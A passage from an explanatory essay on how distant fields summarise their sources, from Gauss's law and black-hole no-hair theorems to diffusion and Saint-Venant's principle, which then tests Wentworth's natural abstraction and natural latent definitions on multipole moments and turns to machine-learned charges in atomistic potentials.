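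The Sun's attraction falls below a₀ at about 7,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where only comets and other small bodies travel. Vokrouhlický, Nesvorný and Tremaine (2024), in *Testing MOND on small bodies in the remote solar system*, simulated such bodies over the Sun's lifetime, including the pull of passing stars and the Galaxy's tides. Newtonian gravity reproduced the observed distribution of comet energies, but Bekenstein and Milgrom's theory did not, even after reasonable changes to μ and to the planets' early history. More elaborate versions of MOND, in which the departure from Newtonian gravity disappears on small scales, remain possible.

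### When the flux changes with distance

Many field equations contain a term that depends on the potential itself:

∇²φ = f(φ)

If a spherically symmetric field obeys ∇²φ = f(φ) outside the source, the flux of ∇φ through a sphere changes by 4πr² f(φ) dr between r and r + dr. The Debye–Hückel equation is the linear case, with f(φ) = κ²φ. Its flux fades with distance, but doubling the charge still doubles the field everywhere outside the source. If f is nonlinear, the far field may hardly depend on the charge.

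An old model of the atom shows this. In 1927 Llewellyn Thomas and Enrico Fermi independently treated an atom's electrons as a gas whose density is proportional to φ^(3/2). Outside the nucleus the potential obeys

∇²φ = Cφ^(3/2)

where C contains only constants of nature. Try φ = c/r⁴. The left side is 12c/r⁶ and the right side is Cc^(3/2)/r⁶, so c must equal (12/C)². The charge of the nucleus does not appear, and the potential of every neutral atom in the model approaches this one solution. A mercury nucleus has eight times the charge of a neon nucleus, but 0.54 nanometres away the model gives mercury a potential only about 1.5 times as strong. Real atoms differ from the model at such distances because it ignores electron shells. As a mathematical example, though, it shows that a source's total can drop out of the far field.

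Colour charge, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons, has no usable far field. The gluons that transmit the force carry colour themselves, and the field between a quark and an antiquark stays in a narrow tube. As the two move apart, the force between them remains roughly 160,000 newtons, the weight of a 16-tonne lorry. Before a quark can be isolated, the stored energy creates a new quark and antiquark, and each of the resulting pieces has zero total colour. Bekenstein and Milgrom note that physicists had already used an equation of the same form as theirs, with a very different μ, in classical models of this confinement. A law in divergence form therefore doesn't guarantee a useful far field, because the flux from one charge may all end on another nearby.

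Quantum effects can reveal a total that has no classical far field. Preskill and Krauss (1990), in *Local Discrete Symmetry and Quantum-Mechanical Hair*, consider a vacuum filled with a condensate of particles of charge N, in units of the smallest charge. The condensate screens any electric field exponentially. But it can absorb or supply charge only in multiples of N, so it can't cancel the remainder of a particle's charge Q divided by N.

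To detect the remainder, an observer would need a cosmic string, a thin tube of magnetic flux that some theories of the early universe predict. If the string contains a flux of 2π/N in suitable units, carrying it once round a charge Q shifts the phase of the quantum state by 2πQ/N. For N = 3, a charge of 1 shifts the phase by 120 degrees and a charge of 2 shifts it by 240 degrees. Charges of 1 and 4 give the same shift, so the observer can't tell them apart. Nobody has found a cosmic string, and the proposal is a thought experiment.

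### The mass of a star in Einstein's theory

In general relativity the energy of a gravitational field is itself a source of gravity, so fields don't add. Even so, the empty space around any spherically symmetric body has the Schwarzschild geometry, which depends on only one number, the mass M. This result, Birkhoff's theorem, dates from the 1920s and holds even while the body pulsates or collapses, provided it stays spherical. Such a body emits no gravitational waves because there are none of order 0, and a charged ball that swells and shrinks emits no light for a similar reason.

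The mass in Birkhoff's theorem is the sum of the masses that the body's parts would have if they were far apart, minus the mass equivalent of the binding energy. For a uniform ball with the Earth's mass and radius, the binding energy is 37 million joules per kilogram, which reduces the mass by 4 parts in 10¹⁰. For a neutron star the reduction is roughly a tenth. A distant observer measures the resulting mass and can't determine the two contributions separately.

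Astronomers have tested whether M also determines how a body falls. The neutron star PSR J0337+1715 orbits a white dwarf, and both fall towards a second white dwarf farther out. If gravitational binding energy fell differently from other kinds of energy, the neutron star and its close companion would accelerate at different rates. In 2018, astronomers timing the neutron star's pulses reported that the rates agree to within about 3 parts in a million.

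Physicists treat neutron stars and black holes as points with a mass and a spin when calculating their orbits. The main error comes from tides. A companion at distance r raises a bulge on a body of radius R, and for two similar bodies the bulge changes the energy of their attraction by a fraction of about k(R/r)⁵. The number k measures how easily the body deforms and is about 0.1 for a neutron star. For stars of radius 12 km, the fraction is about 2 parts in a million at a separation of 100 km and one part in a thousand at 30 km. Gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars in 2017 put an upper limit on this deformation, and therefore on the stars' radii. The point-particle summary therefore fails only in the last moments before a collision, when the observer can learn something about the stars' interiors.

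### Black holes have almost nothing to summarise

The quadrupole and higher moments of a rotating star depend on what it is made of, but according to the no-hair theorems, a settled black hole is determined by its mass, electric charge and angular momentum. *Black Holes* (2017), a review, takes this result as the starting point of the debate about lost information. An uncharged rotating black hole has the Kerr geometry, with infinitely many non-zero moments that all follow from its mass M and angular momentum J. Its quadrupole moment has the size J²/(Mc²), while that of a neutron star with the same mass and spin is several times as large.

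If a black hole forms with other moments, it loses them by emitting gravitational waves. A black hole of about 60 solar masses does this in a few milliseconds, and the frequencies of the waves depend only on its mass and spin. In January 2025 the LIGO detectors recorded an unusually strong signal from such an event, GW250114. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations identified two of the expected vibrations in the signal and found that their frequencies agreed with Kerr's prediction to within about 30 per cent. This is still a fairly loose test, because the theorem allows no deviation.

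A black hole's charge remains measurable from outside even though nothing can leave the hole. Emory Bunn and Matthew McIrvin explain why in *Answer to Question # 67*. The field at a point outside depends on charges from which a light signal could have reached that point. For a black hole that formed by collapse, these are the charges of the infalling matter before it crossed the horizon, so no signal from inside is needed.

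### Many interiors, one exterior

The no-hair theorems describe a black hole after it has settled. Gluing theorems apply to any source at a single instant, and are the gravitational counterpart of the construction that gives many charge arrangements the same Coulomb field.

In general relativity, the geometry of space at any moment and its rate of change must satisfy the constraint equations, which play the part of Gauss's law. In 2000 Justin Corvino showed that, for empty space at an instant when nothing is moving, one can keep any bounded region unchanged and make the geometry exactly Schwarzschild's beyond some larger radius. Corvino and Richard Schoen later extended the result to cases with motion, where the outer geometry is Kerr's. *General Relativity and Gravitation* (2014) describes both theorems.

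*Corvino's construction using Brill waves* outlines a procedure similar to the one for electric fields. One blends the two geometries between radii R and 2R, then corrects the violation of the constraint there. A correction exists if R is large enough and the outside geometry has the right parameters. *The Constraint Equations* identifies these parameters for data without motion as the mass and the three coordinates of the centre of mass. In electromagnetism, only the total charge has to match.

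When motion is included, ten numbers have to match, namely the energy and three components each of momentum, angular momentum and the centre of mass. A Kerr black hole has exactly ten adjustable numbers if one can shift it, tilt it and set it in motion. *Constructing Solutions of the Einstein Constraint Equations* explains that the theorem also requires the original field to fade quickly enough for its total momentum and angular momentum to have definite values.

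A Kerr field observed at a great distance at one instant is therefore compatible with a huge variety of interiors, none of which needs to be a black hole. As with electric fields, the join doesn't normally last, because waves spread from the gap. It is also unclear how such a join could form in nature. *Corvino's construction using Brill waves* says that no physical interpretation seems to be known. Astronomers can still infer the moments of an ordinary star from its orbiting planets, because the star's field has had plenty of time to settle.

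### Is there more information at infinity?

Some physicists argue that a distant observer has access to far more than ten numbers. *Soft Hair on Black Holes* (Hawking, Perry and Strominger, 2016) starts from a set of conserved quantities that includes the total charge. To calculate one, an observer multiplies the electric flux in each direction through a very large sphere by any chosen function of direction, then adds up the results. A constant function gives the total charge. Every other function gives a further quantity, called a soft charge, whose value in the distant past equals its value in the distant future if the directions are reversed.

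Soft charges depend on how fast electric charges move. Suppose a charge leaves the origin at 80 per cent of the speed of light. When light from its departure reaches an observer straight ahead, the charge has covered four fifths of the distance, and its field at the observer is nine times that of a charge still at the origin. At the same distance behind, its field is a ninth of the stationary charge's. If all the charges are at rest, the flux at great distances is the same in every direction, so the soft charges give only the total charge and not the dipole moment.

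In classical physics, a settled black hole has no soft charges apart from the total. Hawking and colleagues argue that in quantum physics, a zero-energy photon on the horizon can change the black hole's quantum state without changing its mass. Two black holes that differ in this way must then evaporate into different radiation, because soft charges are conserved. They estimate that the number of these modes is about the horizon's area divided by the Planck length squared, or about 4 × 10⁷⁷ for a black hole of the Sun's mass. If the modes recorded what fell in, they could help to explain how information survives evaporation.

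Hawking and colleagues did not claim to have shown this. They expected the gravitational version of these modes to be too few to account for a black hole's entropy, and left open whether other kinds would suffice. *The information loss paradox* (2019) also points out that applying the relevant symmetry to a black hole adds no soft charge, much as moving an object sideways gives it no momentum. Mehrdad Mirbabayi and Massimo Porrati objected in 2016 that one can describe each particle together with the zero-energy photons that accompany it. The zero-energy part then separates from the rest of the process, and the conservation laws do not constrain the radiation that carries energy. If they are right, soft charges exist but carry no information about what fell in.

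A stronger claim is that in quantum gravity all the information in a region is available near its boundary. Chandramouli Chowdhury, Olga Papadoulaki and Suvrat Raju described a procedure for recovering it in anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a boundary. Observers all round the boundary act on the fields near them, then measure the total energy from the gravitational field far from the source, as they could for a star. Only one state, the vacuum, has the lowest energy, and in it the fields near the boundary are entangled with those inside. By trying many different actions and recording how often they measure the lowest energy, the observers can work out the state inside.

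In electromagnetism, the total charge does not determine the state, because many different states have zero charge. Gravity differs because its flux measures energy. *Recovering information in an asymptotically flat spacetime in quantum gravity* (2022) extends the question to asymptotically flat spacetime, and *Holography of Information in a Ball of Finite Radius* (2024) extends it to a finite region.

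Giddings disputes how much these arguments establish. He and Donnelly had shown that, for weak fields, one can arrange a particle's gravitational field so that observers outside detect only the ten totals. He later found that, in the leading approximation, the extra information available far away is exponentially small for fields with mass and vanishes at infinity. Both sides agree that the totals are measurable, but they disagree about whether exact quantum gravity makes the rest measurable in principle, and no experiment can settle that now. Astronomers can ignore the question, since the procedure requires near-perfect measurements on identical copies of the system.

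### What survives in time

Something similar to a far field appears in diffusion, with time in place of distance. Let u be the density of a dye that spreads through still water according to the heat equation:

∂u/∂t = ∇²u

Vázquez (2023) explains in *A survey on mass conservation and related topics in nonlinear diffusion* that the density at late times approaches M times a standard bell curve, where M is the total amount of dye. The drop's original shape matters less and less.

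Solutions of the heat equation retain more information about a source than solutions of Laplace's equation. Equal amounts of dye in a uniform ball and in a thin shell of the same radius a never reach exactly the same distribution. At time t the densities at the centre still differ by a fraction of about a²/(10t), which is 0.1 per cent when t = 100a². They differ because the ball and shell have different mean-square radii, which have no effect on a static field outside the source.

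Linearity isn't necessary for the total to survive. The porous medium equation, which describes gas seeping through rock, is

∂u/∂t = ∇²(u^m)

with m greater than 1. Its solutions don't add, but they too approach a standard shape that depends only on M. For m = 2 in three dimensions, doubling M multiplies the density at the centre by 1.32 and the radius of the cloud by 1.15, so the volume grows by about half. Vázquez notes that the proof has nothing in common with the one for the heat equation, although the conclusion has the same form.

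In three dimensions, the rule breaks when m is between 0 and 1/3, because diffusion in the thin outskirts of the cloud becomes so fast that matter escapes to infinity. The total then tends to zero, and for many starting distributions it reaches zero at a finite time. The equation still has the form of a conservation law, so matter can leave a region only through its boundary, but that doesn't prevent matter from being lost at infinity.

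### Loads on a bar

Engineers use this kind of summary whenever they replace the complicated pressure of a bolt or clamp with a single force. They rely on a principle that the French engineer Adhémar Barré de Saint-Venant formulated in the mid-19th century. Changing how a load acts on a small part of a body, while keeping its total force and turning effect the same, changes the stresses only near the load.

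The simplest analogue is heat flowing steadily along an insulated bar of width w. The temperature obeys Laplace's equation, but the sides stop the heat from spreading out, so uneven patterns at one end fade exponentially instead of as powers of distance. The slowest-fading pattern falls as e^(−πz/w), where z is the distance along the bar, so 4 per cent remains after one width and 0.2 per cent after two. The total heat current is the same through every cross-section.

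In an elastic bar, three components of force and three of moment (turning effect) play the part of the heat current. If no other forces act on the bar, they must balance across any cut, so all six reach every cross-section undiminished. *Closed-form Saint-Venant solutions in the Koiter theory of shells* (2020) uses this to find solutions for curved sheets, specifying only the total force and moment at the end and not how the load is spread along the edge. The principle also extends to some nonlinear equations. *Stagnation zones for $\mathcal{A}$-harmonic functions on canonical domains* (2008) proves a version for a family of equations in divergence form that includes the weak-field form of Bekenstein and Milgrom's law.

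Buchholz and Dörner (2026), in *A discrete Saint-Venant principle for finite element discretizations of elliptic problems*, show that the numerical solutions engineers compute on a mesh have the same kind of decay. The distance over which the details of a load fade still depends on the structure. *High-Performance Vision-Based Tactile Sensing Enhanced by Microstructures and Lightweight CNN* (2024) compares loads with equal totals in a computer model and emphasizes that the material must be free to redistribute the stress. Thin-walled beams and open frames offer few paths for this, so the details of a load can matter many widths away.

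## Do multipole moments meet the definitions of a natural abstraction?

An engineer who replaces the pressure of a bolt with a single force and an astronomer who replaces a star with its mass both ignore most details and keep a few totals. Wentworth has proposed two mathematical accounts of this pattern. One concerns information that passes through many layers. The other, developed with David Lorell, concerns a variable that separate observers can each work out. The static field is simple enough that we can test both accounts on it by direct calculation.

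### Information passed from layer to layer

Wentworth named *The Telephone Theorem* after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the message and M₁, M₂ and so on the whispers. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ is the average amount by which learning Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀. It can't increase along the line, because each whisper depends on everything earlier only through what came just before it. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and far down the line each step loses almost nothing.

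Suppose a step loses exactly nothing. A player who has heard Mₙ learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁, and now the reverse is also true. Hearing either whisper, or both, therefore leads to the same probabilities for M₀. If fₙ(Mₙ) stands for these probabilities, then

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with certainty. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. Information either dies out along the line or travels in quantities that successive layers share. In a box of gas, for example, the layers are the states of all the molecules at successive times. Collisions scramble nearly everything, and what lasts is the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

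The equation needs to hold only in the limit. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of size σ in every cut. No string has exactly the length of its parent. But the average length of each generation gets closer and closer to that of the one before, because the errors cancel across more and more strings. Even after infinitely many generations, the average still gives the original length to within an error of σ.

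One reader of the post found the mathematics close to a tautology. In this reader's view, the theorem amounts to two modest facts. An observer who wants to predict M₀ needs to retain only the probabilities that Mₙ implies for M₀, and a chain can't keep losing information forever.

### Concentric spheres in a vacuum

Let M₀ be a static source, and let the layers be the potentials on spheres of radius 2a, 4a, 8a and so on. The proof requires a finite amount of information at the start, so suppose the source is one of a finite list of candidates. The first step loses a lot of information, because candidates that differ only by a silent source have the same potential on the first sphere. Later steps lose none, because the potential on each sphere determines the potential on the next, and vice versa.

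Successive spheres share all the multipole moments. From one sphere to the next, the pattern of order l weakens by a factor of 2^(l+1), but an observer who knows the factor can undo it. Wentworth's post describes a similar case, in which a thermometer some distance from a toaster measures air that is systematically cooler than the toaster. He counts this difference as part of how the temperature is encoded, and only unpredictable air currents as noise. By that standard, the weakening of even the hundredth moment's pattern is an encoding, which an observer can reverse. The theorem therefore holds for static fields in a vacuum, but it selects infinitely many moments.

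Lang and his co-authors had objected to the theorem on this ground in *Natural Abstractions*, where they distinguish what it proves from what people take from it. The theorem places no limit on the size of the surviving summary, and it applies equally to chains that preserve everything. Wentworth replied that intuitions from physics had for a while led him to assume that deterministic constraints imply low dimension, and that this is arguably false in general. Vacuum electrostatics is a counterexample from physics. A short summary of his programme on the website of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research centre, more carefully presents low dimension as an empirical finding, and adds that something like it must often be true for science to work as it does.

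The list of moments a distant observer can learn is short because of noise. With a fixed density of detectors, the signal-to-noise ratio for order l falls as r^−(l+1), so only a few moments stand out at any finite distance. The theorem applies in the limit of infinite distance, where this ratio falls to zero for every order, including the total (l = 0). The limit therefore contains no moments, although it would contain all of them if there were no noise.

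The observer could use more detectors at greater distances r. If their number per unit area grows as r², the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant for the total charge and falls to zero for all the other moments. If the number per unit area grows as r⁴, the dipole moment also remains measurable, and the list has four numbers, the total charge and the three components of the dipole moment. The length of the list in the limit therefore depends on the observer's equipment.

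The total charge has one advantage that doesn't depend on equipment. Suppose the detectors are perfect, but stray electromagnetic waves fill the space around the source, and the observer can measure the field on each sphere only once. By Gauss's law, the waves contribute zero flux through any closed surface, so the observer finds the total charge exactly at every distance. The waves do contribute to every other pattern, and the signals of the higher moments weaken with distance until they are too small to detect against the waves. In this setting the theorem gives the physicist's answer, a single conserved number, because the noise has to obey the field equations too.

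In salt water, by contrast, information about the source is lost with distance. At a salt concentration of 0.001 molar, a charge q at the centre of a sphere one micrometre in radius changes the average flux through the sphere by only about 10⁻⁴³ of the amount it would without the ions. Thermal fluctuations in the enclosed charge are far larger than this change. Successive spheres therefore share nothing that depends on the source, so the summary that survives is empty.

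### Natural latents

The Telephone Theorem concerns one chain and its limit. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that apply at finite distances. In its setup, two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the connection between them with different hidden (latent) variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variables determine hers, whichever ones he uses.

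Their answer is that her variable Λ must satisfy two conditions:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. In the approximate version, the information that they still share once Λ is given is at most some small ε.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after an observer learns either one, which they write H(Λ|Xᵢ), is at most ε.

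A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and the details of distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

To prove this for two observables, suppose Λ satisfies redundancy, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and Bob's variable makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Given the value of Bob's variable, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent but always equal, so they must be constant. Bob's variable therefore determines Λ. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his variable, and Alice's variable must be a function of whichever he chooses. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Λ given Bob's variable is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

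Whether a multipole moment is a natural latent depends on the choice of X₁ and X₂. The total charge is not a natural latent when X₁ and X₂ are two pieces of the source. If the charges of the pieces are independent, neither piece determines the total. Fixing the total also makes the pieces dependent, because the charge of one then gives the charge of the other. X₁ and X₂ therefore have to be measurements made far from the source.

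### Two readings of one charge

Put two detectors on opposite sides of a source, each at a distance r, and let each measure the potential with an independent Gaussian error of size σ. Multiplying a reading by r turns it into an estimate of the total charge Q, and turns the error into σr. If only the total and the dipole moment matter, the two estimates are

X₁ = Q + D/r + error

X₂ = Q − D/r + error

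where D is the component of the dipole moment along the line through the detectors. Suppose that before measuring, the observers expect D to be of typical size d, with a Gaussian distribution.

For mediation, the question is how much the estimates still share when the observers know Q. They share only the dipole term. Its effects on the two estimates are opposite, and the strength of the correlation between them is

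ρ = d² / (d² + σ²r⁴)

For Gaussian variables, the information they share is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Far away this is close to

d⁴ / (2σ⁴r⁸)

Doubling the distance divides the shared information by 256. For masses, if the observers measure from the known centre of mass, the dipole term vanishes and the quadrupole becomes the leading term. The shared information then falls as 1/r¹², so doubling the distance divides it by about 4,000. The total therefore satisfies mediation more closely as the observers move away.

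Redundancy is harder to satisfy. Suppose the detectors are far enough away to ignore the dipole, and before measuring, the observers expect Q to be of typical size s, again with a Gaussian distribution. Let S = s²/(σ²r²), which is the square of the signal-to-noise ratio. One reading gives ½ ln(1 + S) nats of information about Q, and two readings give ½ ln(1 + 2S). The second reading therefore adds

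½ ln [(1 + 2S) / (1 + S)]

When the signal is strong, this approaches ½ ln 2, which is about 0.35 nats or half a bit, so the gap remains however precise the detectors are. Averaging two equally good readings always shrinks the error by a factor of √2, which gives the same amount of information whether the error is a tonne or a microgram. When the signal is weak, the second reading adds almost nothing, but only because neither reading gives much information about Q.

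The failure is worse under the strict definition. H(Λ|Xᵢ) is the information still needed to specify Λ exactly once Xᵢ is known. If Λ can take any value in a continuous range and Xᵢ is a noisy reading of it, this is infinite, so the condition fails for every finite ε.

Adding detectors on each side makes S larger but doesn't reduce the half bit. Another option is to use many observables and require only that leaving out any one of them makes little difference. Wentworth and Lorell do this for a die of unknown bias, where any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all of them. Similarly, the last of 1,000 equally good detectors adds only about 0.0005 nats of information about the total charge. But the same is roughly true of the dipole moment, so this version of the test doesn't single out the total charge. Their error bound also worsens as the number of observables increases,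 so they prefer to divide the rolls into two groups of 500. The second group then adds about half a bit of information about the probability of any one face.

Rounding the mass replaces one problem with another. Suppose the observers round the mass to the nearest step, with steps 100 times as wide as the error of one reading. One reading leaves about 0.02 nats of uncertainty about the step, nearly all from masses close to the boundary between two steps. But the readings also locate the mass within its step, so they still share about 2.8 nats of information once the step is known. Smaller steps reduce this shared information but increase the uncertainty about the step.

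Wentworth and Lorell's example has the same structure. They flip a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and take the median of each batch, which shows whether heads or tails were more common. They calculate that one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The median therefore nearly satisfies redundancy, but it doesn't make the batches independent. The bias does make them exactly independent, but it can't satisfy strict redundancy. So the gap affects any continuous quantity that observers estimate with error, not only those in gravity and electrostatics.

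### Why whole units of charge help

The charge of an isolated body is a whole number of proton charges e. If an observer's error is much smaller than e, one reading identifies the whole number, and a second reading can't refine it. The half bit disappears because the charge can't take values between whole multiples of e.

For example, take a source of radius a whose dipole moment is typically about ea, and detectors whose error corresponds to a charge of 0.1e at a distance of 100a. For a molecule with a radius of one nanometre in a vacuum, that is an error of 1.4 millivolts at 100 nm. The error in charge grows in proportion to distance. Suppose also that the observers regard a wide range of whole charges as equally likely to begin with, and ignore the quadrupole and higher moments. The two conditions then have these errors:

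| Distance r | Information the readings share, given the charge (nats) | Doubt about the charge after one reading (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10a | 2.0 | 0.000002 |
| 30a | 0.18 | less than 10⁻²⁷ |
| 100a | 0.00005 | 0.000002 |
| 250a | 0.00000003 | 0.12 |
| 1,000a | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 |

The total charge is an approximate natural latent over a range of distances. Closer to the source, mediation fails because the two readings also share information about the dipole, and farther away, redundancy fails because noise keeps a single reading from determining the charge. At around 100a the approximation is excellent. By Wentworth and Lorell's bound, any variable of Bob's that makes the two readings there independent must determine the charge to within 0.000004 nats. At 1,000a the bound is about 2.8 nats and guarantees almost nothing. Better detectors would extend the range outwards.

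Close to the source, the observers could restore mediation by adding the dipole moment to their summary. Each side would need several detectors to separate the dipole from the total charge. But a dipole moment can take any value, so each of its three components brings back a gap of at least half a bit.

Rounding to a whole number of elementary charges is practical only when the charge is small. For a body with a billion excess electrons, an error of 0.1e is one part in ten billion. Mass cannot be rounded this way, because masses are not whole multiples of any unit. An iron atom weighs about one per cent less than the protons, neutrons and electrons that make it up, and the difference is the mass equivalent of their binding energy. No measurement of a planet's gravity could resolve the mass of a single atom either. Satellite tracking determines the strength of the Earth's gravity to about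 two parts in a billion, which corresponds to the mass of some 10⁴³ protons. The mass of a star, Wentworth's original example, therefore always falls half a bit short of redundancy between two observers.

Half a bit is small compared with what the observers agree on. If each knows a star's mass to one part in a million, and their prior uncertainty was about as large as the mass itself, a single reading has given about 14 nats (20 bits). Both would write down the same first five or six digits. The definition is strict because it requires one observer's variable to be an exact function of the other's. For continuous quantities, a looser standard, such as agreement to within a stated error, seems closer to what scientists mean when they say that two laboratories have measured the same mass.

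### Aims and instruments

The observer had to choose the density of detectors in the first test and the size of the error in the second. Several critics argue that this dependence on the observer undermines the idea of natural abstractions. Soto (2024) makes this argument to Wentworth in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, using the example of a gas. Pressure is a useful summary for people because they care about large-scale behaviour, but it would be useless to someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule.

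Wentworth replied that aims matter less than this suggests. Collisions are chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements nobody can predict the molecule's position much later any better than the pressure, temperature and volume allow. If the aim is finer still, such as predicting the tenth digit of the molecule's position, no summary helps, and there is nothing to abstract. Soto answered that the choice of summary then depends on what the observer's senses can distinguish. Wentworth agreed, but he expects capable observers to overcome the limits of their senses, as people did when they built infrared cameras. Some aims encourage this because they require preparing for many possibilities, as in a game whose players learn the winning conditions only near the end.

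A static source illustrates both sides. An observer might care only about the mean-square radius of a distant charge distribution. This quantity has no effect on the static field outside the source, so the observer can't learn it from that field, however much they care about it. Wentworth makes the same point about the tenth digit. The observer could still learn the radius by, for example, putting the source in salt water, where it affects the potential outside. Such observers would have a different list of useful quantities, but they would get it by changing the physical situation.

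Two observers can differ more sharply if they use different instruments. Suppose each has two detectors on opposite sides of the source, at the same distance and with the same precision. One observer wires the detectors so that their readings add, which measures the total but never detects the dipole moment along that line. The other wires them so that the readings subtract, which measures this dipole moment but never detects the total. The two observers then have no measured quantity in common, even though they are observing the same field.

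Alfred Harwood would regard this as typical. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, he argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. He lists four things they must have in common: their instruments, their environment, the limits on their memory and computing power, and their goals. To show why goals matter, he describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. A player needs the idea of a top half if points come from black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, but not if they come from black pixels in the middle and white pixels round the rim. Harwood thinks that once the natural abstraction hypothesis includes all four conditions, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

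Wentworth accepted that the environment must be mostly the same. Observers in a vacuum and in salt water, for example, would disagree about whether a distant charge matters, and he wouldn't count that against the hypothesis. He rejected the other three conditions for sufficiently capable systems. Different instruments raise the level of ability that convergence requires, and failure to converge under different goals or constraints would be good evidence against the hypothesis, if the goals reward general ability. He also claimed that each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weaker systems may use different parts of the set, but he doesn't expect systems to be spread over a continuum of alternatives.

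We can test discreteness with a static source. Suppose two observers use different axes and origins. Each wants a finite list of linear measures of the source that can be found from the outside field, and each wants to be able to work out their own list from the other's. Rotating the axes mixes the 2l + 1 moments of order l with one another, so a list that includes one of them must include them all. Moving the origin mixes lower orders into higher ones, so a list that includes order l must include every order below it. The observer can therefore choose only the highest order to include. The possible lists have 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on numbers, and these are the lists that physicists use.

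The symmetry of space alone does not produce these lists, which also depend on Laplace's equation. In salt water, a charge q has an effective total of q about an origin at the charge, but 1.175q about an origin one Debye length away. About that second origin, it also has moments of every higher order. In salt water, therefore, no finite list of moments about one origin is enough to calculate the same list about another.

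The static case also gives some support to a compromise that Harwood reports. Alex Altair had suggested to him that small changes in a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, so that a large change would require exponentially different goals. Precision has a similar effect on which multipole moments an observer can measure. At a distance r, each further order is weaker by a factor of about a/r, so measuring p further orders takes instruments about (r/a)^p times as precise. At 100a, each further order takes about 100 times the precision, so an instrument ten times as precise as another will typically measure at most one more order.

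Wentworth thinks a system could do without natural abstractions by modelling every detail, but only with enormous computing power. He thinks reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use them. Greengard and Rokhlin's multipole method fits this description well, since it is fast and has a guaranteed error bound. But other summaries are also efficient and correct. For example, a program could replace a cluster with a few charges on a surface around it, chosen to reproduce the outside field to the same accuracy. The two programs would store different numbers that contain nearly the same information. Wentworth and Lorell's theory allows for this, because it identifies a natural latent only up to relabelling, but somebody who searched the second program's memory for a quadrupole moment might not find it.

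### Soares's doubts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shares Wentworth's hope of finding concepts that any capable mind would use, but he questioned Wentworth at length about the mathematics and came away unconvinced. One theorem he examined concerned the information that survives when one repeatedly redraws each variable in a system given the others. Soares found that it applied only to infinitely many variables and that its conclusion was not the limit of anything true of finite systems. He objected that the theorem can't explain the concept of a window, because the world has only finitely many windows.

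Wentworth later acknowledged that he had underestimated how hard the finite case would be. The conditions for natural latents partly address this, because they need only two observables and come with explicit errors. The static field requires a finite treatment because, in the limit of infinite distance, an observer retains either every moment or none, depending on the noise. The short lists of moments that astronomers and chemists use exist only at finite distances.

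Soares's second doubt concerned the theorem that, roughly, if a large set of data has a summary whose size stays small as the data grow, the probabilities must belong to a standard family. He objected that the theorem assumes a small summary exists, which is what needs explaining, and Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap. The field equation fills this gap for static fields, because it implies a multipole expansion that converges quickly at a distance, but nothing comparable is available for windows.

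Soares also expects that if the definition is loose enough to include windows, there will be many natural abstractions, and which ones a mind uses will depend heavily on its design, training and aims. In the static case there are many multipole moments, as Soares expects, but their order does not depend on the mind.

His best case for the idea was a gas, where he saw a wide plateau between two kinds of predictor. One uses the total energy and predicts a molecule's velocity as well as any realistic intelligence could. The other knows the exact starting state and simulates everything. On the plateau between them, more knowledge doesn't improve the prediction. In ordinary air, each collision multiplies an error by about 300, so an observer would need about twenty billion correct digits at the start to predict a molecule's path for one second, even without quantum uncertainty. A static source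 in a vacuum has no such plateau. At a distance of 100a, two more digits of precision reveal the dipole moment, another two reveal the quadrupole, and each further pair reveals the next order.

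## Do learning systems that see only motions and forces find the same numbers?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a network that learns to predict physical systems should arrive at charge and mass, or something equivalent, without being taught them. Several groups have trained networks on forces or orbits, and how strongly their results bear on this prediction depends on what the designers built in. A network that must give every body one number and combine the numbers by Coulomb's law can find good values for them, but that doesn't show that a network without these constraints would use one number per body.

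### One hidden number per atom

Chemists simulate liquids and molecules by repeatedly calculating the force on every atom. They usually get reliable forces from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, but the calculations are slow. Machine-learning potentials imitate these calculations. Most of these potentials add up an energy for each atom that depends only on its neighbours within about 0.5 or 0.6 nm, so they miss the electric force between ions farther apart.

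Latent Ewald summation, which Bingqing Cheng of the University of California, Berkeley introduced, supplies the missing part. It works as follows:

1. For each atom i, a network turns a description of the atom's surroundings into one hidden number, qᵢ.
2. The program treats the hidden numbers as charges and adds up a long-range energy over all pairs of atoms:

   E_long = (1/4πε₀) Σ qᵢqⱼ erf(rᵢⱼ/(√2σ)) / rᵢⱼ

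The function erf rises from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.1 nm, it is practically 1 beyond 0.4 nm, which leaves Coulomb's law. For a simulated box that repeats in every direction, Ewald summation calculates the sum efficiently. An ordinary short-range model supplies the rest of the energy. Training adjusts both parts until the total energies and forces match the reference data, which contain no charges.

The designers supply Coulomb's law and the rule that each atom has one number. The data determine the numbers, which can vary with an atom's surroundings.

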